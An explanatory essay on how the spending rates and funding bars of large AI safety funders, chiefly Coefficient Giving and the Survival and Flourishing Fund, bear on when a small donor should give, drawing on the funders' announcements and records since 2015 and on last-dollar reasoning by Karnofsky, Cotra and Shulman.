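# How the spending rates of large AI safety funders affect when individual donors should give

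## Who are the large funders, and why does their pace matter to a small donor?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Non-profit organisations do much of this work, and most of their philanthropic funding comes from a few large funders, especially Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Individuals give much smaller sums, and how much good their gifts do depends partly on how quickly the large funders spend, both this year and in later years.

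A donor who has set aside $10,000 for AI safety in December 2026 still has to decide when to give it. She could give it that month to a small project that no foundation has looked at, or to a well-known research group that is also waiting for a funding decision from Coefficient Giving. She could also hold it in a savings account or in a donor-advised fund, which gives her the tax deduction immediately and lets her choose the charity later.

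### The funders

Most of the grant money that Coefficient Giving recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Good Ventures holds the money, and Coefficient Giving's staff look for projects and recommend grants. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it changed its name on 18 November 2025, it tied the change to its goal of helping more funders (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Funders other than Good Ventures already accounted for about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

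Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving advises them on how quickly to do so. In March 2025, Berger still called it an open question whether to advise much faster spending because of AI. In a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, Tuna regretted a slow start on lead poisoning and said that she and her colleagues try to spend down faster.

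Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes it as a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations, and donors then decide where their own money goes. Twelve evaluators advised Tallinn in 2025, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). SFF expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, though not all of it for AI safety. Three of the rounds, at $2 million to $4 million each, are for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

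Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and runs its own funds. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, mostly between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill funding gaps that are too urgent for slower funders.

Public estimates from August 2026 give a sense of proportion:

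| Funder | Estimated giving to AI safety |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million in 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million in 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $10 million a year |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3 million a year |

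The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that also funds animal welfare. Three of the figures are based on the funders' own announcements. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reported that the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year. Macroscopic Ventures wrote in a job posting that it planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the $30 million for SFF is the midpoint of its announced range. Several other figures are little better than guesses. The Longview figure is double the growth in its published total over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure is a guess at the AI part of a much larger budget, which The Next Web put at $1 billion or more for the year. The rows also overlap, because these funders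 sometimes give through one another.

On these numbers Coefficient Giving supplies a little over half of the total, down from roughly 70 percent in 2025. Berger said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story. It is still a large funder, meaning one whose choices change what is left for others to fund. SFF has about a thirtieth of its budget but also counts as large, at least for the work that Tallinn particularly favours, such as efforts to restrict AI development. The donor's $10,000 is one part in 100,000 of what Coefficient Giving plans to commit this year. It won't change Coefficient Giving's strategy, though it might slightly reduce the size of a single grant.

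### The vocabulary

A funder's *spending rate* is the money it gives in a year, in dollars or as a share of its capital. For Good Ventures, the share is hard to estimate. Its latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, and Coefficient Giving was on track to give about $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, according to The Next Web. That is about 20 percent of Good Ventures' assets, but the true share is probably lower, because other donors supply part of the $2 billion and because Tuna and Moskovitz have moved their shares in the AI company Anthropic into a non-profit that they have not named. About half of the $2 billion is also a one-off surge for GiveWell's recommended charities, so even an accurate rate for 2026 would be a poor guide to later years.

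Announced totals often count *commitments*, the money a funder promises to a grantee, often over several years, rather than *payments*, the money it has actually transferred. Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. A tally of commitments puts the whole sum in the year of the promise, while equal instalments would come to less than $23 million a year. A large annual total can therefore overstate how much money the field has received so far, because much of it arrives later. But a grantee with a three-year commitment has already filled part of next year's funding gap, so a donor who waits a year to help it may find that it needs less money.

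A *funding gap* is the additional money a project could use well but does not yet have. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and an expansion budget of $5.1 million. If the research group had raised only the baseline, its gap would have been $1 million, roughly the cost of three more full-time posts and their related expenses.

The *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to put its most important bets first, so a good proposal can still fall below the bar. A funder can spend more because it has lowered its bar, hired more grantmakers or found better projects, so a higher spending rate doesn't prove that the bar is lower.

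A funder's *last dollar* is the least valuable dollar it ever expects to spend from its present capital. Suppose a foundation expects the weakest grant it will ever make to buy one month of a junior researcher's time for $10,000. Ignoring investment returns, an extra $10,000 today is worth one more such month to the foundation, no matter how good this year's grants are.

*Funging*, from "fungible", happens when a large funder gives less to a project because someone else gave. Suppose a research group needs $300,000 and a foundation is willing to supply all of it. If a small donor gives $10,000 first, the foundation gives only $290,000. The group still receives $300,000, and the foundation keeps the other $10,000. The *offset share* is the fraction of the small gift that large funders cancel out by giving less, now or in later years. Here it is 100 percent. It would be zero if the foundation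 had given $300,000 regardless and the group had a good use for the extra $10,000.

### How the pace of large funders reaches a small gift

How quickly a large funder spends affects which projects lack money, whether the funder offsets a small donor's gift by giving less itself, and how much a donation can accomplish later. In the same year, some of these effects can favor giving now while others favor waiting.

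When a large funder slows down, strong projects that it would otherwise have supported need money from elsewhere, and $10,000 can fund something that a foundation would gladly have funded. When it speeds up, it funds those projects first, and what remains is weaker on average, or too small or too unusual to suit a foundation. This assumes that the funder reviews every project and rejects only those below its bar, but in practice some projects go unfunded because nobody had time to read the proposal. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), which draws on his work at Coefficient Giving, estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says that the shortage of grantmakers means much of the new money may take years to reach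 projects. Coefficient Giving itself named staff time as its main constraint in the same post in which it reported over $1 billion in commitments.

Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, agreed in 2025 that a shortage of grantmakers had held his area back, but added that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for money when they went looking. This is some evidence that large funders are not overlooking many good projects, though it covers only one kind of work, and a donor with friends in the field might find projects that a foundation would miss. The funding gap can also widen while a funder keeps up its pace, if applicants multiply faster than its budget. Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that SFF's money was "getting ridiculously contested", after a year in which he had given more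 than he had promised.

A large funder's pace affects whether it will offset a small donor's gift by giving less itself. It can only offset gifts to projects it would have supported anyway, and a foundation that is spending quickly and searching widely is more likely to support the donor's favourite project. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's backers, and any of them could in principle respond to outside gifts by giving a little less. But a funder that is spending quickly may not adjust for small gifts. Coefficient Giving wants its strongest grantees to raise their ambitions and has shortened its investigations, and a grantmaker that is urging a group to spend more has little reason to cut its own grant by $10,000 because a small donor gave that much.

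The pace of large funders also affects how much a donor's $10,000 will achieve if she waits to give it. If they are about to spend much more, they will fund the best opportunities before she does, and a dollar in 2028 will do less than a dollar now. Coefficient Giving offers another reason to give early, which is that organisations need time to hire and plan, "so resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years." Jeff Kaufman, a well-known individual donor, has acted on similar reasoning. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he explains that he and his wife had given half of their income since 2014 and drew on their savings to give 81 percent in 2025, partly because people who have made money from AI will probably give more soon and early gifts can prepare organisations to use that money well.

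Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a donor deciding in December 2026 has to choose a few months before seeing what they do. No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. The founders can revoke their pledges, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes, and the share price fell below the offer price within a week.

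The wave of new funding could also fail to arrive, or recede. Tallinn and Moskovitz probably have much of their wealth in AI companies, as Austin Chen suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), and a crash in the value of those companies would then shrink old and new funders together. Someone who had kept $10,000 in cash could give when few others could, and to organisations that had just hired on the strength of multi-year plans. This would be a strong reason to hold some money back if funding were as valuable after a crash, but one of the people whose comments Chen collected suggested that it might be worth much less. Presumably a collapse of the companies would go with slower AI progress, and so with less urgent danger.

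## How fast have large funders spent, and did they do what they announced?

A donor who waits a year to give has to guess what the large funders will do in the meantime, mostly from their own announcements. Since 2015, the funders have fairly often spent more or less than they said they would. In the early years Good Ventures spent well below its limit, and more recently the funders have tended to give more than they announced. Only the FTX Future Fund broke its promises outright, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed in November 2022.

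Some of the announcements use the word *longtermist*. Open Philanthropy applied it to its work on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), because it valued that work mainly for its effect on the long-run future.

| Date | Announcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Good Ventures will give at most 5% of its available capital a year | Under $20 million through Open Philanthropy in 2015, plus about $44 million for GiveWell's top charities: below the limit |
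| December 2016 | The 5% limit stays | Over $100 million in 2016, plus $50 million for GiveWell's top charities: still below the limit |
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund will give at least $100 million in 2022, and could give up to $1 billion | About $132 million by the middle of the year, then collapse in November |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist commitments for about a month | The pause ended around December, and the funding bar stayed higher |
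| January 2023 | Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding will be flat or up in the coming years | Up: $198 million for AI safety and biosecurity in 2024, and $416 million in 2025 |
| 2023 | SFF will distribute $9 million to $21 million in its second round of the year | $21.29 million |
| September 2026 | Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 | $352 million in August alone |

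### The 5 percent limit

In 2015 Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell, and its staff were advising Good Ventures on how much to give while still learning how to choose grants. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set a limit of 5 percent of available capital a year. Private foundations in the United States must pay out at least that much, so a budget below 5 percent would have been low by the standards of other big foundations. Tuna and Moskovitz could also expect their investments to earn about 5 percent a year after inflation, so giving within the limit would leave their capital intact for later. GiveWell expected the percentage to rise as the staff grew and became better at judging grants.

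Good Ventures didn't reach the limit in 2015 or 2016. Holden Karnofsky (2016), who had co-founded Open Philanthropy and was then running it, wrote in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* that the year's grants were over $100 million but still "well short" of the budget. He recommended another $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. If the total was about $150 million and still below 5 percent of available capital, that capital must have been more than $3 billion.

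Open Philanthropy gave about $11 million to AI safety in 2016, half of it for a new research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Karnofsky compared the year's results with the plans in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, and giving had exceeded most of the dollar targets. Open Philanthropy had hoped to give at least $10 million each to biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, and it gave about $21 million, $20 million and $15 million respectively. It fell short on a mixed group of American policy causes, where Karnofsky had guessed $10 million and the grants came to roughly $3 million to $4 million, apparently because the staff member in charge had spent his time on other things.

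Karnofsky planned to hold Open Philanthropy's grantmaking at about the same level in 2017. He thought it could "fairly easily" have given more, but at least for that year he chose the slow pace so that he could think harder about how to divide money between causes.

### The FTX Future Fund and the pause of November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the Future Fund's money. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and potentially much more, to AI safety, biosecurity, economic growth and several other causes. It passed the minimum within months, reporting 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first progress report, and expected to add another $25 million soon. Even with that addition, the total would be less than a sixth of the $1 billion it had mentioned as possible.

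FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. They expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. A grantee that had hired people because of such a commitment now had to pay their salaries without the grant.

In November 2022, within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments for what it hoped would be about a month. It had no money in FTX, but projects that the Future Fund had supported would now be asking it for money. Its own capital had also fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. Its spending had been rising, and it expected the number of good applicants to keep growing. During the pause it honoured existing commitments and still approved some urgent grants, especially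 small ones.

The pause lasted about as long as planned, although it left some projects short of money. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy explained how it had set its new funding bar. The leaders of its grantmaking teams ranked nearly every longtermist grant from the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-associated funders, and Karnofsky merged the rankings into one list. He and his colleagues then divided the list into tiers, calculated the cost of funding everything above each possible cut-off, and compared it with a sustainable annual budget. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own recent longtermist grants, by value, would have passed outright and another 30 percent conditionally. Its best single guess for the total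 that would have passed was 55 percent.

The sustainable budget came from a calculation of how long the money should last. If a foundation earns a real return of r a year and wants to use up its capital in T equal annual payments, each payment is this share of the starting capital:

s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a return of 5 percent, a foundation that wants to spend all its money in 20 years can give about 8 percent of its starting capital each year. Over 50 years it can give about 5.5 percent, and if it gives less than 5 percent it never runs out. Open Philanthropy estimated that its spending under the new bar could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. Its planned rate was therefore about 4 percent of the capital it counted as available for longtermist work, so by its own example figures that capital would have kept growing. Open Philanthropy counted this capital conservatively,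 assuming that only 30 to 50 percent of all its money would go to such work.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless predicted that its longtermist funding would stay flat or rise in the coming years because so many good projects had lost their other funder. The prediction seems to have held. One reader of the post added up 142 published longtermist grants from July 2021 to the end of 2022 and got about $235 million, or roughly $157 million a year. Coefficient Giving later reported committing $198 million to AI safety and biosecurity in 2024. The two counts cover slightly different grants, so I would take them as evidence that funding rose, but not of how much.

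In early 2024, Open Philanthropy reported that over the previous two years its assets had fallen by half and then regained half of the loss, leaving them at about three quarters of their peak. Its annual giving across all causes nearly doubled over the same period, to more than $750 million, so the share of its capital that it gave away rose even faster. It kept the higher bar but aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, which by then included AI safety and biosecurity, over the next few years if it found enough cost-effective grants.

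### From $168 million to over $1 billion

The increase came much sooner than that. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is about three times the 2025 figure. Its biosecurity commitments grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

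Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments vary widely from month to month. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the 2026 total comes to $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million each. A few very large grants account for much of the variation. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The grant is the funder's largest for AI safety so far, and nearly equals everything it committed in 2024. An estimate of annual spending based on a single month could therefore be far too high or far too low. Multiplying August's total by twelve, for example, gives more than $4 billion.

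Many of the new grants also cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. If, for illustration, Coefficient Giving paid half of each year's commitments immediately and half the following year, grantees would receive about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. They would receive another $500 million in 2027 even if Coefficient Giving made no new commitments that year. Payments would therefore rise and fall later than commitments.

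### Why other figures for 2024 are so much lower

Coefficient Giving now reports that Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024. That total includes technical research, security and *fieldbuilding*, which means training people and supporting the organisations that bring them into the field. People who follow AI safety funding often put the total at about $50 million, a figure from Berger's review of that year that covers only technical AI safety research projects. Both figures count commitments, so a delay between promise and payment can't explain the difference.

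A figure of about $64 million also circulates for 2024, but its origin is unclear. It may come from adding up published grants, which would tend to give too low a total because Open Philanthropy's public database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger warned that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. Outside counts can also exceed the funder's own. One count of 226 published grants for 2025 reached about $400 million, compared with the official $351 million, probably because it included a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

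Charles (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction in 2025?* Their final estimate was $75.5 million, and Coefficient Giving's own figure for the year is more than four and a half times as high. The forecasters may have had a narrower set of grants in mind, but the count of published grants gives an even larger total, so scope probably explains only part of the error. Only 23 people took part over almost four years, and some may never have updated an old guess. But they could still revise their estimates until 31 May 2025, nearly three months after Berger had called the earlier pace of technical spending too slow. On a companion question about 2030, the forecasters' median was $142 million and the top of their range was $395 million. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than twice that upper figure in 2026.

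### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF publishes an estimate before each round, and the totals have been fairly close to it. For the second half of 2023, it estimated $9 million to $21 million beforehand and later expected to distribute $21.29 million, according to a copy of its announcement on the grants site Granted AI. At Tallinn's request, this total included $9.62 million in grants organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Without them, the round would have come to $11.67 million, near the bottom of the range.

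The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives a total of $34.92 million for 2025, while the amounts in SFF's main announcement for that year add up to $34.33 million. A similar gap appears in the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), where some additional funding counts towards the money SFF expects to distribute but not towards the money its evaluators recommend. Neither 2025 figure measures actual payments, since some recommendations never become grants.

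The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that it would give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, with $14 million to $28 million going to its main round, which covers AI among other subjects, and the rest to three themed rounds. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86 percent of SFF's 2025 money, or roughly $30 million, went to AI. Even if the 2026 main round reached $28 million and all of it went to AI, SFF would give AI safety slightly less than in 2025. This is easy to miss because the $30 million midpoint of the overall 2026 estimate looks close to the 2025 total. SFF scheduled the main recommendations for September and the themed ones for November, with the last payments due by the end of March 2027.

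Tallinn also publicly pledged to give, in each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The minimum for 2024 came to $42 million, and he reported $51 million in grants in his overview for that year. The formula protected him from having to give more than he could afford after a crash, but it made the minimum hard to plan around, because a fall in the price as late as the last day of December could still lower it.

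### Why the funders were slow, and what changed

Open Philanthropy most often blamed a shortage of staff. In 2015 it lacked managers, and in 2024 its staff still said a lack of capacity was the main reason for its low AI spending. Berger said it had searched unsuccessfully for a senior outsider to lead the technical safety programme, which Favaloro took over only in late 2024. But the shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Coefficient Giving's annual AI commitments have grown roughly sixfold in two years while staff time is still, by its own account, its main constraint.

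The biggest change at Coefficient Giving is in how much money each grantmaker can move. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, it approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after the first conversation. Grants have also become much larger, and most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. It could presumably have taken some of these steps earlier, but it could not have taken all of them, since few safety organisations in 2016 could have used $70 million. It will take some years to tell whether quicker investigations let through more bad grants.

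The funder also doubted there were enough good projects. Karnofsky saw few opportunities to reduce AI risk in 2016, and Berger later admitted that disappointing results from earlier technical grants had made Open Philanthropy cautious for too long. He thought he and his colleagues had been slow to see how much more valuable the research became once AI systems were capable enough for researchers to test ideas that had been speculative.

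A commenter on the January 2023 post asked why Open Philanthropy was planning for 20 to 50 years when many forecasters expected transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) much sooner. He suggested considering a plan of five to ten years for AI risk. By the formula above, that would mean giving between 13 and 23 percent of the starting capital each year, compared with the 4 percent that Open Philanthropy's figures implied. Someone replying on the funder's behalf said it would be clearer which projects mattered just before transformative AI arrived, and the funder would want money left for them. They added that even a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI took longer was some reason not to spend everything early.

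By 2026 Coefficient Giving had come much closer to the commenter's view. It now thinks transformative AI is more likely to arrive within a few years, and it expects a wave of new donors who will need strong organisations to fund. This doesn't show that the reserve was a mistake, because a funder that had spent everything by 2025 could not have committed $352 million in a month. But saving money in 2023 meant losing years in which a larger field could have been growing, and later spending can't recover them.

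Other critics thought the bar itself was too high. One reader of the November 2022 announcement urged Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending considerably over the following year. Another accepted that the bar had to rise after such a large loss of funding, but added that a funder who expects to lower its bar later should lower it now. If the funder rejects a project today that would do nine units of good per $10,000, and expects to accept projects next year that do eight, it would do more good by funding the better project now and one fewer of the weaker ones next year. A third reader replied that some of the projects FTX had funded deserved to close, perhaps with a few months' money to help their staff move on.

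The argument about the bar is hard to settle because Open Philanthropy defined its tiers by reference to particular grants and never published the list, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sixfold rise came from a lower bar. The case that it should have hired sooner is much stronger, at least for technical research and information security. Berger conceded this for both, and wrote of the technical programme that "we're now playing catchup."

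### How far ahead an announced rate is useful

An established funder's announcement has been a reasonable minimum for its spending that year. Open Philanthropy beat most of its targets for 2016, and SFF reached the top of its range in 2023. The main danger is that a funder suddenly loses the money behind it, as the Future Fund did nine months after its launch. But as of December 2026, the year covered by the $1 billion figure is almost over. For 2027, Coefficient Giving has said only that it aims to keep growing as long as it finds projects worth backing. A donor could reasonably plan on another year of high spending, but would be unwise to count on spending tripling again.

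The funders' record indicates little more than the direction of their spending two years ahead. A prediction for 2026 based on the 2024 total would have been too low by a factor of about six. An overestimate is just as possible, because the money depends on volatile shares and on the judgement of a few people.

A three-year forecast can be correct but too vague for planning. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted in January 2023 that its longtermist funding would stay flat or rise, but the prediction would have been just as correct if funding in 2025 had been $200 million instead of $416 million. Individual multi-year grants are a better guide. Open Philanthropy kept honouring its commitments in late 2022, after a year in which its capital had shrunk, and Epoch AI's new grant runs for three years. A donor who wonders whether Epoch AI will need her $10,000 in 2028 can learn more from that grant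 than from any estimate of Coefficient Giving's total funding.

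## What does a large funder's last dollar tell a small donor?

Even if the donor knew exactly how much Coefficient Giving would spend in 2027 and 2028, she would still need something to compare her $10,000 with. Good Ventures' advisers have the same problem on a larger scale, because any money they don't recommend for a grant stays invested and can fund something later. They deal with it by estimating how much good the last dollar Good Ventures spends will do. Their estimate matters to small donors too, since a small donor can in principle get her own money to do as much good per dollar.

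### From cash transfers to the last dollar

In 2015 GiveWell planned to recommend that Good Ventures make a grant only if it looked significantly better than giving the same amount in cash to some of the poorest people in the world. A funder could give away very large sums in cash at any time in the next couple of decades, so it did not need to fund anything worse. To compare cash transfers with grants in the United States, the staff assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes an extra dollar worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The average American earned about 100 times what someone receiving cash from the charity GiveDirectly lived on. A grant that mainly helped Americans therefore had to produce benefits worth more than $100 for every dollar spent.

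This test was hard to apply to AI safety because nobody could say confidently how much a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe. One reader, Evan Gaensbauer, raised this problem in the comments and guessed that Open Philanthropy would at first fund work on such risks in order to learn. GiveWell had allowed for this by not requiring a comparison with cash for the earliest grants in a new cause.

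A year later, Karnofsky no longer thought cash transfers were the right comparison. A dollar that Good Ventures saves adds to the final grants it makes as it uses up its capital, so that dollar is worth whatever those grants achieve. They could achieve far more than cash transfers if Open Philanthropy found an outstanding use for billions of dollars in the meantime. Karnofsky imagined four ways this might happen. He and his colleagues might come to put much more weight on future generations, or on animals. They might also find that a cause such as AI risk or biosecurity had room for billions of dollars, or find something nobody had thought of yet. As a rough illustration, he gave each possibility an independent 10 percent chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's top charities in 2016.

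If a dollar to those charities is worth 1, and the last dollar is worth nothing when none of the four possibilities comes true, the calculation is:

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

expected value of the last dollar = 0.34 × 5 = 1.7

The last dollar does more good, and the true figure would be a little higher because Good Ventures could always fall back on cash transfers. GiveWell estimated that its other top charities were three to seven times as cost-effective as cash. If cash is a fifth as cost-effective as those charities, the total rises to about 1.8.

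The result depends more on whether the four chances are independent than on their exact size. If they are independent, each has to be only about 5.4 percent for the last dollar to match the top charities. But if the four possibilities always came true together or not at all, the chance of a fivefold improvement would be 10 percent, and the last dollar would be worth 0.5, or about 0.7 with the cash transfers included. The possibilities are probably partly correlated, since a funder who starts to care more about future generations will usually also see more reason to spend billions on AI risk.

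Karnofsky put little trust in the estimate. He called his views on the subject "extremely tentative, rough, and unstable" and thought he should have spent more time on it that year. He also found the new benchmark much less useful than the old one for judging individual grants.

He also didn't follow it strictly. If the last dollar was better than the top charities, Good Ventures should have given those charities as little as possible, but he still recommended $50 million. The minimum and maximum could differ by more than $100 million a year, and charities would struggle to plan if the funder switched between them whenever he changed his mind. So a large funder's current grants can be worse, by its own estimate, than the grants it is saving for. A small donor shouldn't assume that a project beats the last dollar just because a large funder supports it.

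### Cotra's estimate for long-term causes

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later studied what the last dollar would achieve in causes that aim to protect the long-run future. She explained the method in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Spending a dollar today means giving up what the last dollar would have achieved, so each year the funder should fund everything it can find that would achieve more per dollar than that, and save the rest of its money.

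One of Cotra's colleagues was building a model of how much to give each year to causes that help people alive today. In the model, the funder's capital grows at a constant rate while giving opportunities get worse at another constant rate, because other funders take them or the problems shrink by themselves. The best plan is to give away a constant share of the capital every year, which could be anything from zero to nearly everything, depending on the two rates.

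Cotra didn't think a constant share would be right for AI risk. She expected good opportunities to be most plentiful roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, few people would be available to fund, and later events might undo what they achieved. After that period, there might be so much money that each extra dollar would add little. Her median forecast for transformative AI was 2055, which puts the best years for spending between about 2045 and 2050. But she also saw a 12 to 15 percent chance that it would arrive by 2036, and in that case the best years would begin in 2026 or earlier.

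In the interview, Cotra estimated a cost of roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). This estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, a field that could absorb a great deal of money. She considered the estimate conservative and thought that AI safety work was more cost-effective at the time.

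Her figure is therefore a floor that rules out clearly weak projects, but a project that beats it could still be much less cost-effective than the funder's true last dollar. At $200 trillion per world, a $10,000 gift has to lower existential risk by one part in 20 billion to meet it, and nobody can measure a change that small. The figure also depends heavily on how much a donor values future generations. For someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive now, it is $25,000 per life, several times what GiveWell's top charities need to save one.

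The estimate was also unfinished. Shortly after the interview came out, Cotra said in *AMA*, an online question session, that she was still working on the value of the "last long-termist dollar".

### Shulman's minimum standard

Karnofsky and Cotra were trying to help a foundation decide when to spend. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also consulted for Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to individuals in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016). His advice was for donors who want to do as much good as possible on average and don't mind a high chance that a particular gift achieves nothing.

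If the donor thinks that a large funder's staff are better than she is at choosing projects, she could give them her money, as Warren Buffett has done with the Gates Foundation. Open Philanthropy had no arrangement for accepting such gifts in 2016, so Shulman suggested an indirect way to do it. The donor gives $10,000 to a project that the funder is going to support anyway, and emails the funder to ask it to reduce its own grant by the same amount. The project receives as much as it would have without her, and the funder has another $10,000 to spend.

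If the funder agrees, the donor's gift does as much good as the funder's marginal dollar, the one it would add to or cut from its plans. For a funder that is saving most of its money, this is its last dollar. So the donor never has to settle for a gift that does less good, and whenever she gives to another project, she is implicitly betting that it will do more. Shulman thought this was a bold bet against an organisation with full-time staff, but he had recommended such gifts to other donors for years.

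A small donor only has to beat the weakest use the foundation will ever make of its money, not its average grant. By the time it spends that money, the foundation will have learned more about what works but also used up many of the better opportunities. Shulman put Good Ventures' resources at around $10 billion. Its grants of roughly $150 million in 2016 were about 1.5 percent of that, so its last dollar was probably far in the future.

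The detour would be awkward to use now. If Coefficient Giving employed all 60 people in Hazell's upper estimate of the world's AI safety grantmakers, and each worked 2,000 hours a year, each would have to commit more than $8,000 an hour to reach $1 billion in a year. An hour spent arranging a $10,000 reduction would delay nearly as much money as it freed. The donor could get the same result without contacting the funder if it already adjusted its grants to what other people give, but she would have to know that it did.

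### Can a small donor do better?

To do more good than the large funder's last dollar, the donor needs a reason why the funder hasn't already paid for her project. One of Shulman's reasons is that a foundation has more to lose from a controversial grant. The grant could damage its reputation, upset its staff or take up its managers' time, which could affect billions of dollars of later giving. A grant that is a bad idea for the foundation can therefore be a good one for someone with $10,000. This still seems to apply. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. A small donor still has to consider how a controversy could harm the rest of the field, because that harm isn't any smaller when the gift is small.

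A charity may also need money from more than one source. If it has a single funder, its researchers may hesitate to publish findings that the funder would dislike, and the charity may collapse if the funder leaves. But a small gift does little to reduce this dependence. A group with a budget of $4 million would need 200 gifts of $10,000 to raise half its budget from other donors.

American tax law gives small gifts one advantage. To qualify as a public charity, which brings favourable tax treatment, an organisation must normally get at least a third of its support from the general public, government and other public charities. One donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 percent of total support. For the group with $4 million, all of a $10,000 gift would count, but only $80,000 of a private foundation's $2 million grant would. Shulman doubted that this mattered for many charities,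 because the status may not be essential to them and the test often doesn't apply, for example when a donor supports a programme inside a university.

A small donor can also spend more time on each dollar. According to Shulman, Open Philanthropy was giving away well over $1,000 per hour of staff work in 2016. A donor who spends two working days on a $10,000 gift gives away about $600 an hour, and the difference has probably grown since then. But the average overstates the difference for most grants, because a few enormous ones account for much of the money but much less of the work. A grantmaker may well spend longer investigating a group for a $200,000 grant than the small donor would.

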